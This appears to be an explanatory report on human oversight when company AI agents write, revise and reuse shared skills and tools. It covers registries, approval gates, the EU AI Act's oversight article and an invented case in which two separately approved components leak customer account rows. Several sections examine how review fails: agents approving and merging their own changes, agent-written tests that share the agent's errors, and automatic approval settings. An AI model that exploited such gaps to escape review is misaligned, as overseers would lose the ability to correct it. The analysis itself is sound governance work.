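# Human oversight when AI agents in a company reuse what other agents have made

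## How one agent's output becomes another agent's capability

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling software tools, and has some freedom to choose those steps. Agents often write something that outlasts the task, such as a script, instructions or a small tool. If the company keeps it where other agents can find it, the next agent with a similar task does not have to work out the procedure again. A component is anything an agent can load or call in this way. An agent-made component is one that an agent wrote or revised, whether or not a person reviewed it.

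People often oversee these components by reading the script and approving its use. The approval covers one version, for one purpose, at one time. Other teams' agents may later load the component, combine it with things the approver never saw, and change it. How much the approval is still worth depends on how agents reuse the component.

### Agents, tools, skills and registries

A large language model (LLM) is only one part of an agent. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula Agent = Loop(LLM + Harness). The harness is the software that connects the model to tools, memory and outside knowledge. The loop is the repeated cycle in which the model takes in the situation, picks an action and sees the result. If asked for last month's invoice totals, a model without a harness can only produce text. With a harness that connects it to the accounts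 database, it can run a query, read the error message, correct the query and write the result to a file. The paper uses the term "agent system" for several agents that share tools, memory and knowledge bases, and it counts human support among the shared resources.

A tool here means software that the agent can call, such as a database query or a function that sends an email. Usually somebody else built it, and the agent only chooses when to use it.

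A skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent finds and loads when a task requires it. This definition follows *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the format in 2025. The Agent Skills standard's website lists one required file, SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description and the instructions. Scripts, templates and reference material are optional. An agent loads the folder in stages. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, describes three layers: short metadata that the agent uses to choose a skill, then the instructions, then any code and attachments.

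A skill's description can determine whether an agent uses it. ClickHouse's *Skills*, the documentation for a database company's agent product, lists three ways a skill can come into use: the user picks it from a menu, the model selects it based on its description, or a setting loads it on every turn. When the model selects the skill, no person has decided that it suits the task, and ClickHouse warns that vague descriptions lead to the wrong choice.

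The same Python function can be a tool in one company and a skill in another. Li counts it as a skill if agents propose it, revise it from experience and maintain it. This makes skills awkward to review, because their contents can change without anyone issuing a new release. Griffiths (2026) points out in *Build once, run on any agent* that teams can reuse skills because they are files, while tools and permissions remain specific to the host, the product in which the agent runs. A script that looked harmless in an agent that can only read files may therefore later run in an agent that can also send them.

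The idea of a library that grows as agents work is older than the format. Li names Voyager and LATM, two research systems from 2023, as early examples that stored skills as code. Of the survey's 124 papers, 2 date from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from 2026, up to the cut-off at the end of May.

A registry is a catalogue where people or agents publish, search for and install components. Some companies call theirs a marketplace. A popular public registry is skills.sh, which Anthropic credits to the Chief of Software at Vercel, a web-hosting company. Vercel's *Skills Night* (2026) reported that skills.sh had over 69,000 skills and 2 million installs on 20 February. Jones's *Agent Skills* announced on 22 October 2026 that the standard had moved to the Agentic AI Foundation. It also reported over 1 million published skills, nearly 280 million installations and more than 70 agent platforms that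 support the format.

These are the project's own figures. The foundation now hosts the standard, and its installation figures come from a post by Vercel, which operates the registry. If the February and October counts are comparable, installations per skill rose from about 29 to about 280, so the copying of skills grew much faster than the writing of new ones. But an installed skill may never be used, and the average does not show how many skills hardly anyone installs. Jones presents skills as packaged human expertise, which many of them surely are. The figures do not separate skills that people wrote from those that agents made, and the share that agents wrote or revised remains unknown.

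Companies also run their own registries, where the question of ownership comes up early. An owner is the named person or team that answers for a component or an agent. Melvær, in *Skills are how your company works, written down for agents*, describes the internal platform of the software firm Sanity, where each skill record holds a body, an owner, a visibility setting and categories. Melvær wants each skill to have an owner because somebody has to keep it up to date. The owner may still not know what other teams have since built on it.

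### The life of a component

Li divides the life of a skill into eight stages, from the evidence that justifies it to the records that allow someone to withdraw it. Most of the systems in the survey are research prototypes, so the stages are a better guide to what can happen to a component than to what companies do.

In an invented example, a finance team's agent has to total the month's invoices. Its first query counts credit notes as invoices, so the totals don't match the ledger, and the agent corrects the query until they do. The log of that run is the evidence that the procedure works. The agent uses the log to write a script that saves invoice totals to a shared folder, and a page of instructions to go with it. This report calls the script and its instructions component A.

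At this stage A is only a candidate. Li treats the boundary between candidates and the admitted library as the most important in the cycle, because agents can easily generate plausible candidates and only the check at the boundary filters them. The surveyed systems check candidates with unit tests (small automatic tests with known right answers), trial runs, inspection by another agent, panels of model judges, or analysers that read the code without running it. None of these checks uses a human reviewer, but a company can add one. A system may admit a candidate as mature or tentative, quarantine it, or reject it. In the example, a member of the finance team reads A, sees that it does what the team wants, and approves it.

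The team then publishes A in the company's registry, where other agents can find it. Finding the right component gets harder as the registry fills. In controlled tests that Li reviews, searches of a flat list of skills often began to get worse between tens and hundreds of entries, because each new entry is also a close but wrong match for some other search. The survey also cites a benchmark on which agents used their skills heavily but gained little from them. A high usage count in a registry is therefore poor evidence that a component suits the tasks agents load it for.

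An agent that loads a component usually uses it with others. It may chain several into a composite and save the composite as a new component that contains the old ones. Components can also be combined more loosely, for example when two that never call each other read and write the same file, and this leaves less of a trace.

Agents also revise existing procedures. A procedure that was right in March can be wrong by June because the tasks, the tools or the underlying model have changed, even though the script still runs without an error. Li distinguishes a refinement, which edits the content and leaves the interface alone, from a rewrite, which may change both. The agent that makes the change need not be the one that wrote the original. SkillClaw, one of the surveyed systems, uses interactions from many users to revise the skills they share. Some systems have a rollback rule. PSN, for example,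 reverts a tentative change if success on three recent tasks falls by more than 20%. A rule like this catches a component that has stopped working, but would miss one that still does its job and has begun to do something else as well.

Retiring components is the least developed part of the process. A registry can remove or quarantine a component, but Li observes that a system that can add skills can't necessarily remove or repair them. Removing a component from the catalogue may also leave installed copies in place, along with whatever depends on them.

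Li condenses all this into a record with seven fields, S = ⟨C, π, T, R, φ, ν, ≺⟩. For component A they would read roughly as follows:

- C, the conditions under which an agent should use it: someone wants invoice totals.
- π, the body: the script and its instructions.
- T, when to stop: the file is complete, or an error has occurred.
- R, the interface: its name, inputs and outputs.
- φ, how a system can generate a revision.
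- ν, the check that a new version must pass before it enters the library.
- ≺, the lineage: which version replaced which.

The last two fields matter most to someone who has questions about a change later. Ordinary version control records who edited a file and when but, as Li notes, not which run, check or signal from use justified accepting the new version.

### Two approved components

Elsewhere in the same invented company, a support agent writes component B, which posts files from the shared folder to a supplier's page. The folder holds only invoice totals, which the supplier wants to see, so the support team approves B.

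Some weeks later, an agent revises A because a colleague in finance has asked for more detail behind the totals. The new version also saves customers' account rows to the folder. On its next run, B posts those rows to the supplier's page.

Nobody had changed B, and it did exactly what the support team had approved. In Li's terms, the change to A could pass as a refinement, since A keeps its name and folder, and an agent searching the registry finds the same description as before. But the change affected a dependency, which is a component's reliance on another component, a file, a service or a particular behaviour of one of these. B relied on the folder containing only totals, and nobody had written that down. A graph of which component calls which would show no link between A and B, because neither calls the other. Li also allows a library's metadata to record other links, such as shared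 resources, and an entry of that kind would have connected the two if somebody had made it. The harm came from A and B in combination, and each team had approved only its own component.

### Where a person can act

A person could have stepped in before publication, before an action, or afterwards by audit.

One careful review before publication covers every later use, and the reviewer can take time over it because no work is waiting. But the reviewer has to judge uses that do not exist yet. Component B may not have existed when the finance team first approved A. The revision of A was another chance to review it, if the company's rules treat a revision as a new publication. Even then, the reviewer would have seen a few added lines that write finance data to a folder finance already uses, none of which send data outside the company.

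An approval gate stops work until a person or an automated reviewer allows it to continue. A gate before B's posting step would have shown the file and its destination together, and no reviewer of A or B alone had seen both. The drawback is that the checks are repetitive. If B posts a file every working day, the person at the gate will have opened dozens of harmless files before the bad one arrives, and has to open that one too instead of trusting its familiar name. A gate that shows only "B wants to post a file to the supplier's page" would add very little.

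By the time of an audit, the components have been combined and the supplier has had the account rows for some time. The auditor no longer has to imagine the combination, but needs provenance records to explain it. A provenance record states who or what made a component or file, from which inputs, with which version, and who approved it. With these records, the auditor can trace the posted file's lineage, the chain of earlier files and components from which it derives, back to the revision of A. Without them, the auditor has only a file on the supplier's page and two components whose owners can each show an approval.

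### What the person must be able to do

A person can oversee any of these points and still have no real influence. Oversight is meaningful only if the person can understand what the system does, notice when something is wrong, refuse, stop it, and undo what it has done. Article 14 of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) is one legal statement of these abilities. It requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that gives the people assigned to oversee them these abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate".

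| Ability | Article 14(4), in short | In the case of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Know the system's capacities and limitations; interpret its output correctly | Know that B posts whatever the folder holds, and that A fills the folder |
| Notice | Monitor operation and detect anomalies | See that A's files now contain account rows |
| Refuse | Decide not to use the system, or disregard its output | Reject the new version of A, or decline B's next post |
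| Stop | Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | Halt B in every agent that has loaded it |
| Undo | Override or reverse the output | Take the rows down and restore the earlier A |

Undoing is the weakest of the five here, because deleting the post does not remove what the supplier has already read or copied. Stopping is also harder than it sounds, because the company needs a list of the agents that have loaded B.

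The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output. It concerns oversight of systems "during the period in which they are in use". On a plain reading, a person who approved a component before publication and had no view of it afterward would not satisfy that wording, however careful the review was.

Article 14 is useful as a definition of human oversight, but it legally covers only high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of the fields listed in Annex III of the Act. A pair of components that total invoices and post files would probably not be covered. The article also applies to a system with an intended purpose, which describes a single product better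 than a shared library from which many agents assemble their own combinations.

It also does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products that already have their own EU safety rules. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. For most systems already on the market or in service by then, the rules apply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amended paragraph does not define a significant change, and it is unclear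 whether an agent's revision of one skill among hundreds would ever qualify.

Another amendment affects registries. It requires anyone who supplies tools or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The text published by the Future of Life Institute exempts third parties that make tools or components, other than general-purpose AI models, publicly available under a free and open-source licence. A company that builds an openly licensed skill from a public registry into a high-risk system therefore cannot count on the skill's author for that information and has to find out for itself what the skill does.

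## What companies say they do

For components like A and B, the law mostly leaves companies to make their own rules, and several have described theirs publicly. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) covers the skills its staff share with one another. Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026), from OpenAI, describes a team that built a software product without writing any code by hand. *Claude Code*, by the software company Fin, lists what separates good skills from bad ones. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced the general availability of its Agent Registry in a notice dated 31 August. Li's *Build once, reuse across your agent fleet* (2026), from Microsoft, presents a product for sharing tools among agents. AWS and Microsoft describe what customers can set up, which may differ a good deal from what customers do.

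Anthropic and OpenAI sell the coding agents that their accounts praise, and the figures come from the companies themselves. The unflattering remarks are probably the most reliable part, because a company has little reason to say falsely that its marketplace doesn't manage dependencies or that its engineers don't have to read the code.

| | Anthropic | Fin | Lopopolo's team at OpenAI | AWS Agent Registry |
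|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may publish? | Anyone, to a sandbox folder | Engineers; 153 contributed in three months | Agents, on an engineer's prompt | Anyone the administrator permits |
| Who approves? | Someone accepts a pull request; no approver named | No approval step described | Mostly other agents | A curator, unless the customer turns on automatic approval |
| What happens on a change? | People keep adding to skills; no separate rule given | Updates reach users automatically | Same process as for new code | The edit waits as a draft and the old record stays visible |
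| Are dependencies recorded? | Skills refer to each other by name | Not described | Automated checks limit which code may depend on which | No dedicated field in the record summary |
| Who owns it? | A "skill owner" | Good skills "have owners" | No owner per component described | No dedicated field in the record summary; customers can add one |

### Who lets a component in

At Anthropic, someone with a skill to share uploads it to a sandbox folder on the code-hosting site GitHub and points colleagues to it on Slack. When the owner judges that the skill has gained "traction", they open a pull request to move it into the marketplace. A pull request is a proposed change to shared files that others can inspect before somebody merges it. No central team decides which skills belong in the marketplace. Anthropic does not say who approves the pull request or what that person looks for.

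A good argument for this approach is that a central team could hardly know all of Anthropic's skills well enough to judge them. Hundreds are in active use, ranging from notes on a billing library to procedures for deploying code and deleting unused infrastructure. Colleagues learn where a skill fails by trying it on their own work, which a reviewer who only reads the folder has not done. But traction is evidence that a skill is useful, and something useful can still be faulty. Component B was useful from its first day, yet it posted the wrong rows to a supplier. Colleagues also run a sandbox skill for some time before anyone opens the pull request, so any review comes after the first uses.

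Within three months of starting its shared collection, Fin had 267 skills from 153 contributors, who made up 31% of its research and development staff. Fin describes no approval step. It has published a skill that reviews other skills against seven categories, including security and test coverage, but does not say whether a new skill must pass that review before colleagues receive it.

Fin does want people to look at the results. Its list of bad skills includes those with "nobody looking at output" and those whose output only non-experts evaluate. It also includes skills that build a dashboard on which people make decisions, because they do not fully delegate the work to the agent. Together, these criticisms suggest that experts should judge a skill while they develop it and then stay out of its individual decisions. That saves a lot of repetitive checking, but it makes oversight depend almost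 entirely on judgments that people make before they know what the skill will later run alongside.

The OpenAI team went furthest in handing review to agents. Lopopolo reports that the team started with an empty repository (a shared store of code and its history) in late August 2025. Five months later the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team began with three engineers and later grew to seven. An engineer describes a task to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex makes the change, reviews it, asks other agents for further reviews, answers their comments and repeats the cycle until all the agent reviewers approve the change. People may review the pull request but don't have to, and agents often merge their own pull requests.

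According to Lopopolo, agents did almost all of the reviewing. He does not give the share of pull requests that a person read, so it could have been a tenth or close to none. He says people remain in the loop because they set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and validate outcomes. The agent is supposed to escalate decisions that need human judgment, but it has to identify those decisions itself.

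Agents also made the checks in that repository. Codex wrote the tests, the review comments, the scripts that manage the repository and the programs that enforce its rules. If Codex gets a feature's purpose wrong, it can make the same mistake in the feature's test, and the test will pass.

AWS sells something closer to a conventional approval gate. A registry record starts as a draft, goes to "pending approval", and becomes discoverable only when approved. In its guide to the preview version, AWS assigns the approval decision to a curator or an administrator. AWS's launch post, which HKU SPACE's *Manage agents, tools and skills at scale with AWS Agent Registry* reproduces, describes curators as the human reviewers. Curators might come from finance, security or compliance, so they may know things that the publisher doesn't.

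A customer can also run the registry without any human reviewer. AWS makes manual review the default but offers one automatic rule, APPROVE_ALL, which approves every submission. Customers can also automate part of the review. The registry sends an event when a record is waiting, and the customer's own workflow can then run security scans or look for duplicates. The final decision can be submitted through the registry's programming interface or its console. The status "approved" can mean that a person studied the component, that a scan found nothing, or that the registry approved it automatically without any check. Syngenta, an agricultural company quoted in the launch post, says it reviews and approves every capability before sharing it, but the product does not require customers to do this.

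### What happens when a component changes

Anthropic says most of its best skills began as a few lines and a single "gotcha" (a note about a known trap) and improved because people kept adding to them. Approval of such a skill's first version would cover only a small part of what agents now load. Anthropic describes the pull request that adds a skill to the marketplace but does not say what review later additions require.

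At Fin, the additions spread quickly because the marketplace updates automatically. Fin also wants skills to be updated regularly with new lessons. People can find these by analysing logs of past sessions, or a skill can include an instruction to update itself. An agent could then revise a skill, and other agents would receive the new version without anyone choosing to install it. Fin prefers skills without changelogs or mentions of old methods, because outdated text is usually irrelevant to the agent. A person who opens a skill therefore has to check the repository's history to find out what changed.

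Automatic updating helps with one of the harder problems in retiring components, which is that installed copies stay behind. If the finance team discovered that component A was saving customers' account rows, automatic updating would deliver a corrected version to every user without anyone having to find the copies, though it would also have delivered the faulty version to them.

Microsoft's toolboxes take this further. Li describes them as collections of tools, skills and agents that a company curates and versions in one place and offers to all its agents through one connection. Adding a capability should not require a separate rollout in each application. The toolbox also handles logins to the underlying services, so each agent does not need its own credentials for every tool. A company should therefore be able to cut off a dangerous tool in one place, which is much easier than halting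 component B in every agent that has loaded it. But separate rollouts also gave the people who run the receiving agent a chance to notice that it was about to gain a new ability. Microsoft is previewing a policy feature that enforces approved tool configurations across agents and toolboxes, which a company could use to restore some control over what gets added.

AWS has changed what happens when someone edits an approved record. InfoQ's *AWS Launches Agent Registry in Preview to Govern AI Agent Sprawl* reports a test by Shinya Tahara, a solutions architect, who found that updating any record in the preview version returned it to draft. The publisher then had to resubmit it for approval. Because only approved records were discoverable, even correcting a typo would have removed the component from search until the record was approved again. A publisher could avoid this by leaving an outdated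 record unchanged.

According to Caylent's *Agent Discovery at Runtime With AWS Agent Registry*, editing a listing in the version now on sale creates a new draft revision, and the approved one stays discoverable until a reviewer approves its replacement. Caylent is a consulting firm that has worked with the product since its private beta. An edit still needs approval, unless the customer has made approval automatic, but the old listing no longer disappears while the edit awaits approval.

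The reviewer approves the catalogue record, but the agents and servers themselves run elsewhere, and a team can release a new version while the record still describes the old one. Caylent treats deployment, approval and discovery as separate states that a company has to keep consistent. According to AWS's *Comprehensive registry migration guide*, agent records can synchronise automatically from a web address, but skill records cannot.

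The finance agent's revision of A did not change its name or description. If the script was stored outside the registry record, nobody would have had a reason to edit the record, and the curator would have received nothing to review. Even if a company submits a new revision with every release, the new script could be running before the reviewer has finished the review.

### Dependencies and owners

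Anthropic gives an example much like A and B. One skill uploads files, and another produces a table of data and uploads it. The table skill refers to the upload skill by name, and the model calls the upload skill if it is installed. Anthropic says that neither skills nor marketplaces have a built-in way to manage such dependencies. Because the name doesn't specify a version, a change to the upload skill also changes what happens to the table, and the owner of the table skill may not be told.

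Some skills also depend on data they stored in earlier runs. Anthropic describes one that writes a team's daily status post and keeps a log of every post. On the next run, the agent reads the log to work out what has changed. A reviewer who approved the folder would have seen the instructions, but not the log that builds up later and helps determine the output.

Anthropic logs each time an agent calls a skill, using a hook, a small script that runs at a fixed point in the agent's work. The company uses the log to find popular skills and those that agents load less often than expected. If a log like this also included version numbers and the files each skill touched, it could help someone reconstruct a harmful combination of skills, but Anthropic doesn't mention this use.

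Lopopolo's team has the strictest rules on dependencies. Within each area of the product, code is arranged in layers, in a fixed order from data types to the user interface, and each layer may depend only on certain others. Linters, which are programs that check code against rules, and structural tests reject any other dependency. These checks would have missed the link between A and B through the shared folder, but the team also requires code to check the form of incoming data when it enters, which might have caught the link. If B had checked that each file contained only invoice totals, it would have stopped at the account rows. Somebody would still have had to write down that B expected only totals. It also helps that the team works on one product in one repository, where one set of checks can read everything.

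AWS's *RegistryRecordSummary* lists the fields that a search of the AWS registry can return for each component. They include the name, description, version, status and dates of creation and last update, but not the owner or dependencies. Customers can add both to a free-form metadata section in the full record. According to the launch post that HKU SPACE reproduces, every component needs an owner, a clear lineage and an audit trail. AWS provides an audit trail for actions on the registry itself, such as approvals, but what a component did during an agent's run has to be recorded elsewhere.

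Ownership in these accounts also involves less oversight than the word suggests. Fin lists "have owners" among the marks of a good skill but doesn't say how many of the 267 skills have them. At Anthropic, a skill's owner decides when it is ready for the marketplace, and is also the person most likely to want it there. If the seven engineers on the OpenAI team had divided the code equally, each would have been responsible for more than 140,000 lines that none of them had written.

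### What a slow gate costs

Lopopolo defends the light review on grounds of speed, writing that in a system like his team's, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". The team merged an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, averaging about 670 lines each (a million lines over 1,500 pull requests). If reading one properly took an hour, review would have taken three and a half hours of every engineer's day. Some Codex runs last more than six hours, often overnight, and their results would have waited until morning for review.

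The corrections also took time. Codex copies patterns in the repository, including poor ones, so weak code spreads. The team used to spend every Friday, a fifth of its working week, cleaning up, but stopped because it could not keep pace. It then wrote its preferences down as rules. Background agents now look for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. On the one-hour assumption, full human review would still have taken about twice as much time as the Fridays did, so forgoing it looks reasonable for this product, an internal beta with hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers. Lopopolo warns against assuming that the results carry over to teams that have not invested in similar tooling, and he does not know how well such a codebase will hold together over years.

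He also writes that so few gates would be irresponsible where agents produce less. Whether anyone can reverse a mistake seems to matter more than how much the agents produce. A team can undo a bad merge in an internal product, but it can't take back customers' account rows once a supplier has copied them. In one of Anthropic's examples, a skill that looks for abandoned infrastructure posts its findings to Slack, waits for a set period, and deletes nothing until a user confirms. People can share and revise a skill like that quickly and still have a slow gate before deletion, the one step they can't undo.

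People may also bypass the approval process if it is slow. The business-software company SAP quotes Max Goss, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who expects employees to go around a company's controls if they cannot work with the tools it has approved. A team that waits a month for approval may have its own agent write another version of the component, and the registry will have no record of it. Goss gives no measurements to support his prediction, but the customers quoted in AWS's launch post complain of teams rebuilding what others had already made.

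### Two research platforms

Researchers have built platforms that record much more about each change than the companies say they record. On one of them, SkillWiki, agents govern the library unless a person intervenes. Another, SkillFab, requires a maintainer to approve each package.

*SkillWiki* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) turns documents, scripts and logs of past runs into skills. A graph connects each skill to its sources, earlier versions, runs and dependencies. Every change begins as a candidate. Agents take a snapshot, compare the new version with the old, check for interface and dependency changes that might break something, review the result and release it. By default, this process can run without a person. Users can inspect any stage and intervene, and their decisions override the agents'.

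This is attractive because maintenance continues when people are busy, and anyone who intervenes finds the history already assembled. But people can overrule only the decisions they notice. SkillWiki's own test also provides little evidence of how well the agents filter. Huang and colleagues gave the system 125 source items, of which 99 yielded a candidate skill, and all 99 candidates became governed skills. Every candidate may have been good, but a review stage that approved everything would have produced the same result, and the test included no deliberately bad candidates to distinguish the two. The only demonstration of repair and retirement follows a single skill through its whole life, and the platform has not been systematically tested with tens of thousands of skills.

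In *SkillFab* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the process starts with a request for a missing capability. A developer, who may be an agent, submits a package, and the platform stores an exact snapshot of its files. A maintainer then approves the package or sends it back, and the platform publishes accepted packages as numbered versions. In one demonstration, an outside program had improved an existing skill. The maintainer's packet contained the new text and evidence from the program's tests, and the registry kept both versions. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* says that ordinary version control does not record why somebody accepted a change. SkillFab's packet would fill that gap, provided that the evidence in it is good.

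Xu and colleagues call the process "human-governed", but an agent can also be the maintainer, since the platform lets maintainer agents use the same tool calls as developer agents. In the most detailed demonstration, a script created the accounts of the requester, the developer and the maintainer, and the approval was one more call in the sequence. The package's two files were an instruction page and a short script that identifies a computer's operating system. The run shows that the software can enforce an order of steps, but not whether a human maintainer would catch a harmful package or how long that would take. Xu and colleagues leave reviewers' efficiency to future studies.

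A SkillFab maintainer who received the revised A would see A's files and the changed lines. SkillWiki's graph might show more if its agents had recorded the shared folder as a dependency. Neither paper tests a case in which two individually acceptable skills cause harm together.

### Inventories, traces and missing counts

A company that wants to govern its components needs at least a list of them, and surveys suggest that many companies do not have one for their agents. In a survey by SAP LeanIX, SAP's business for mapping companies' software, 98% of companies had deployed AI agents or planned to, but less than half had "visibility into an inventory" of agents. SAP's summary does not give the number of companies or the wording of the questions, and SAP sells a product, AI Agent Hub, that provides such an inventory.

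The two figures together are also less alarming than they appear. The 98% includes companies that only plan to use agents and may have nothing to list yet. A lack of "visibility" could mean that no inventory exists, or that the person answering can't access it. SAP also cites Gartner for the claim that only 13% of organisations believe they have the right governance for their agents, which measures confidence more than practice. All these figures concern agents, and a company could have a complete list of its agents but know nothing about the skills they load.

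Registries can find some agents without waiting for people to register them. AWS's registry can detect agents that run on AWS's own agent services anywhere in an organisation. According to the launch post, the agents it finds can enter a connected registry as draft records for somebody to review. This should turn up many agents that no one had reported, but it would miss a skill folder in a team's code repository, because the folder is not a running agent.

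*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents obtain permission to act. It looks for three properties: a company can trace each consequential action to a person, the action stays within what that person delegated, and someone can contest it afterwards. It concludes that few of the documented deployments reliably have all three from end to end. The review covers published work, so a company with excellent records but no publications would not appear in it.

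The company accounts have a similar gap, because their figures cover only what was accepted. Anthropic has hundreds of skills in use, Fin had 267, and Lopopolo's team merged about 1,500 pull requests. None of the three reports how many components reviewers rejected, how long reviewers spent on those they accepted, or how often a shared component later caused harm. Without these figures, an outsider can't tell whether review stops one bad component in five or none. The absence of reported incidents doesn't help much either, because an incident may not be traced to its cause. If component B had posted the account rows at one of these companies, the support team might have recorded a data leak without connecting it to a change that the finance team's agent had made to A.

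Some of the missing numbers should be easy to produce. If a registry logs when a record arrived and when somebody approved it, the company can calculate the most time the reviewer could have spent on it, and could publish that next to its rejection rate. Researchers who measure how people review agent-written code use this kind of data, so they do not have to rely on a company's description of its own process.

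## Unsafe combinations of separately approved components

In nearly every approval process in the company accounts, a reviewer judges one component at a time, such as a curator checking a record or an engineer reading a pull request. Even if these reviewers never made a mistake, components A and B could still have sent customers' account rows to a supplier, because neither did anything its own reviewer had reason to reject. This is combination risk, the risk that components judged safe individually do harm when used together.

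A short formal argument shows why approving components separately can't rule out unsafe combinations, but it doesn't show how often they occur. Researchers have tried to count them in public skill collections, but their results differ enormously, mostly because they count different things.

### Capabilities and forbidden sets

A component can be described by its capabilities, the things it lets an agent do, and a policy can be a list of capability sets that no component may contain in full. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses eight capabilities, including reading files, writing files, sending data over the network and starting other programs. One of its ten forbidden sets is {read files, send data out}, because anything with both capabilities could copy a private file to the outside. A research assistant that only reads files passes this rule, and so does a helper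 that only calls a web service. An agent that has loaded both can read files and send data out, so the combination breaks the rule even though each component passed.

A and B need finer labels, because B reads a folder and posts what it finds there, and would fail that particular rule by itself. Take a rule against reading customer accounts and sending data out:

- Revised A = {read customer accounts, write to the shared folder}
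- B = {read the shared folder, send data out}
- Forbidden = {read customer accounts, send data out}

Component A can't send anything out and component B can't read customer accounts, so each passes on its own. Together they have all four capabilities, including the forbidden pair of reading customer accounts and sending data out, so the combination fails.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) state this as a theorem in *Runaway Reaction*, an October preprint. They describe what a component can do as every ordered sequence that uses each of its capabilities at most once. A and B have two capabilities each, and therefore four sequences each: either capability alone, or both in either order. Together they have four capabilities and 64 sequences, 56 of which neither component had on its own. One of those 56 did the damage: read the accounts, write to the folder, read the folder, send the data out.

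By the theorem, if every component passes alone, any violation lies in what the combination adds. Someone who vets A and B separately examines the eight sequences but none of the 56. However, if a combination is safe, its parts are too, because it includes everything that each part could do alone.

The proof is little more than subtracting one set from another, and it is hard to dispute given its definitions. But those definitions are narrow. Separate vetting means looking only at the component in hand. If someone on the support team had asked what else writes to the folder before approving B, the theorem would not have applied to that review. The theorem also doesn't show that any of the 56 sequences is unsafe. Most are harmless or pointless, such as posting from the folder before anything has been written there.

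This problem is older than AI agents. Wang and colleagues cite McCullough, who showed in 1988 that two systems can each keep secret inputs from affecting what outsiders see, but lose that property when connected. They also cite a 2026 proof by Spera about sets of agent capabilities, which they treat as showing that the problem can exist, not how often it does.

### How the number of combinations grows

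One remedy is to review combinations as well. Forty approved components make 780 possible pairs, and reviewing each pair for three minutes would take 39 hours. The actual time would probably be longer, because the companies described earlier have larger libraries and three minutes is not long to read two components and think about what they might do together.

| What somebody reviews | Number | Hours at three minutes each |
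|---|---|---|
| Each of the 40 components alone | 40 | 2 |
| Every pair | 780 | 39 |
| Every group of three | 9,880 | 494 |
| Every pair that includes one revised component | 39 | about 2 |
| Every group of three that includes one revised component | 741 | about 37 |

Reviewing every pair of the 40 components takes one person a working week, and reviewing every group of three takes about twelve. Fin's 267 skills would form 35,511 pairs, which would take one person most of a year at the same pace. Revisions are probably the bigger problem, because they keep coming. Checking one revised component against the other 39 takes about as long as the original review of all 40 individually.

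If the combined capabilities of all 40 components include no forbidden set, then no pair or group of three includes one either, so a computer can clear them all with a single check. Wang and colleagues propose a program that runs this check when a component is installed. It adds the new component's capabilities to those already present, and gives a warning or blocks the installation if the addition completes a forbidden set. On their collection of 1,520 skills, the check took less than a millisecond per installation.

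A sizeable library will usually fail this check. The program that labelled the skills in that collection marked 70.5% as able to send data over the network and 45.6% as able to read files, so a handful of typical skills would complete the forbidden set. After that, the check would report nothing more under that rule, because it reports only forbidden sets that were not there before. A second version gives a person more to work with by listing every existing component with which the new one would complete a forbidden set, but the result is again a list of pairs.

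### Risky pairs in a public registry

Wang and colleagues used their SkillReact framework to measure how often skills that pass a check individually fail it in pairs on ClawHub, a public skill registry. They tried to download all 5,128 entries their crawler found and obtained 1,520. A program then assigned capabilities to each skill by searching its instructions and code for fixed text patterns. On their own, 869 skills contained a forbidden set of capabilities. The other 651 passed, and they form 211,575 pairs. In 47,075 of these pairs (22.25%), the two skills together completed at least one forbidden set.

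Wang and colleagues treat this figure as an upper bound, because the text patterns match mentions of a capability as well as uses of it. A skill whose documentation says "no API keys needed", for example, can count as one that handles credentials. On 50 skills, they compared the program's labels with those of a language model using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Kappa averaged 0.17 over the eight capabilities. It was 0.50 for sending data out but 0.03 for reading files, which is one of the two capabilities in the forbidden set that most of the flagged pairs completed. The errors may have been the model's, but one of the two labellers was often wrong.

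They then audited 200 of the flags, 20 for each forbidden set. Two language models judged each case, and then a human reviewer decided whether both capabilities were real and the risk was plausible. After weighting by how common each forbidden set was, they estimated that 18.2% of the flags were valid, with a confidence interval from 11% to 27%. The reviewer confirmed 2 of the 20 flags for reading files and sending data out, and 9 of the 20 for reading a machine's settings and starting other programs.

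If several flags on the same pair tend to be right or wrong together, this comes to about 4% of all pairs, or roughly 8,600. That figure relies on one auditor, who saw the models' verdicts before judging and upheld all 159 on which the models agreed. A second auditor who hadn't seen the verdicts might have arrived at a different rate.

Suppose a company's 40 components resembled the ClawHub skills that passed alone. The program would flag about 174 of the 780 pairs, and around 32 of those would be plausible risks. Reading only the flagged pairs would take nearly nine hours instead of 39, provided the reader stayed alert even though four out of five flagged pairs were false alarms. Each later revision of a component would produce about nine flagged pairs, one or two of them plausible risks, and reading them would take less than half an hour. Automatic filtering therefore makes checking pairs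 fairly manageable, but SkillReact did not examine groups of three.

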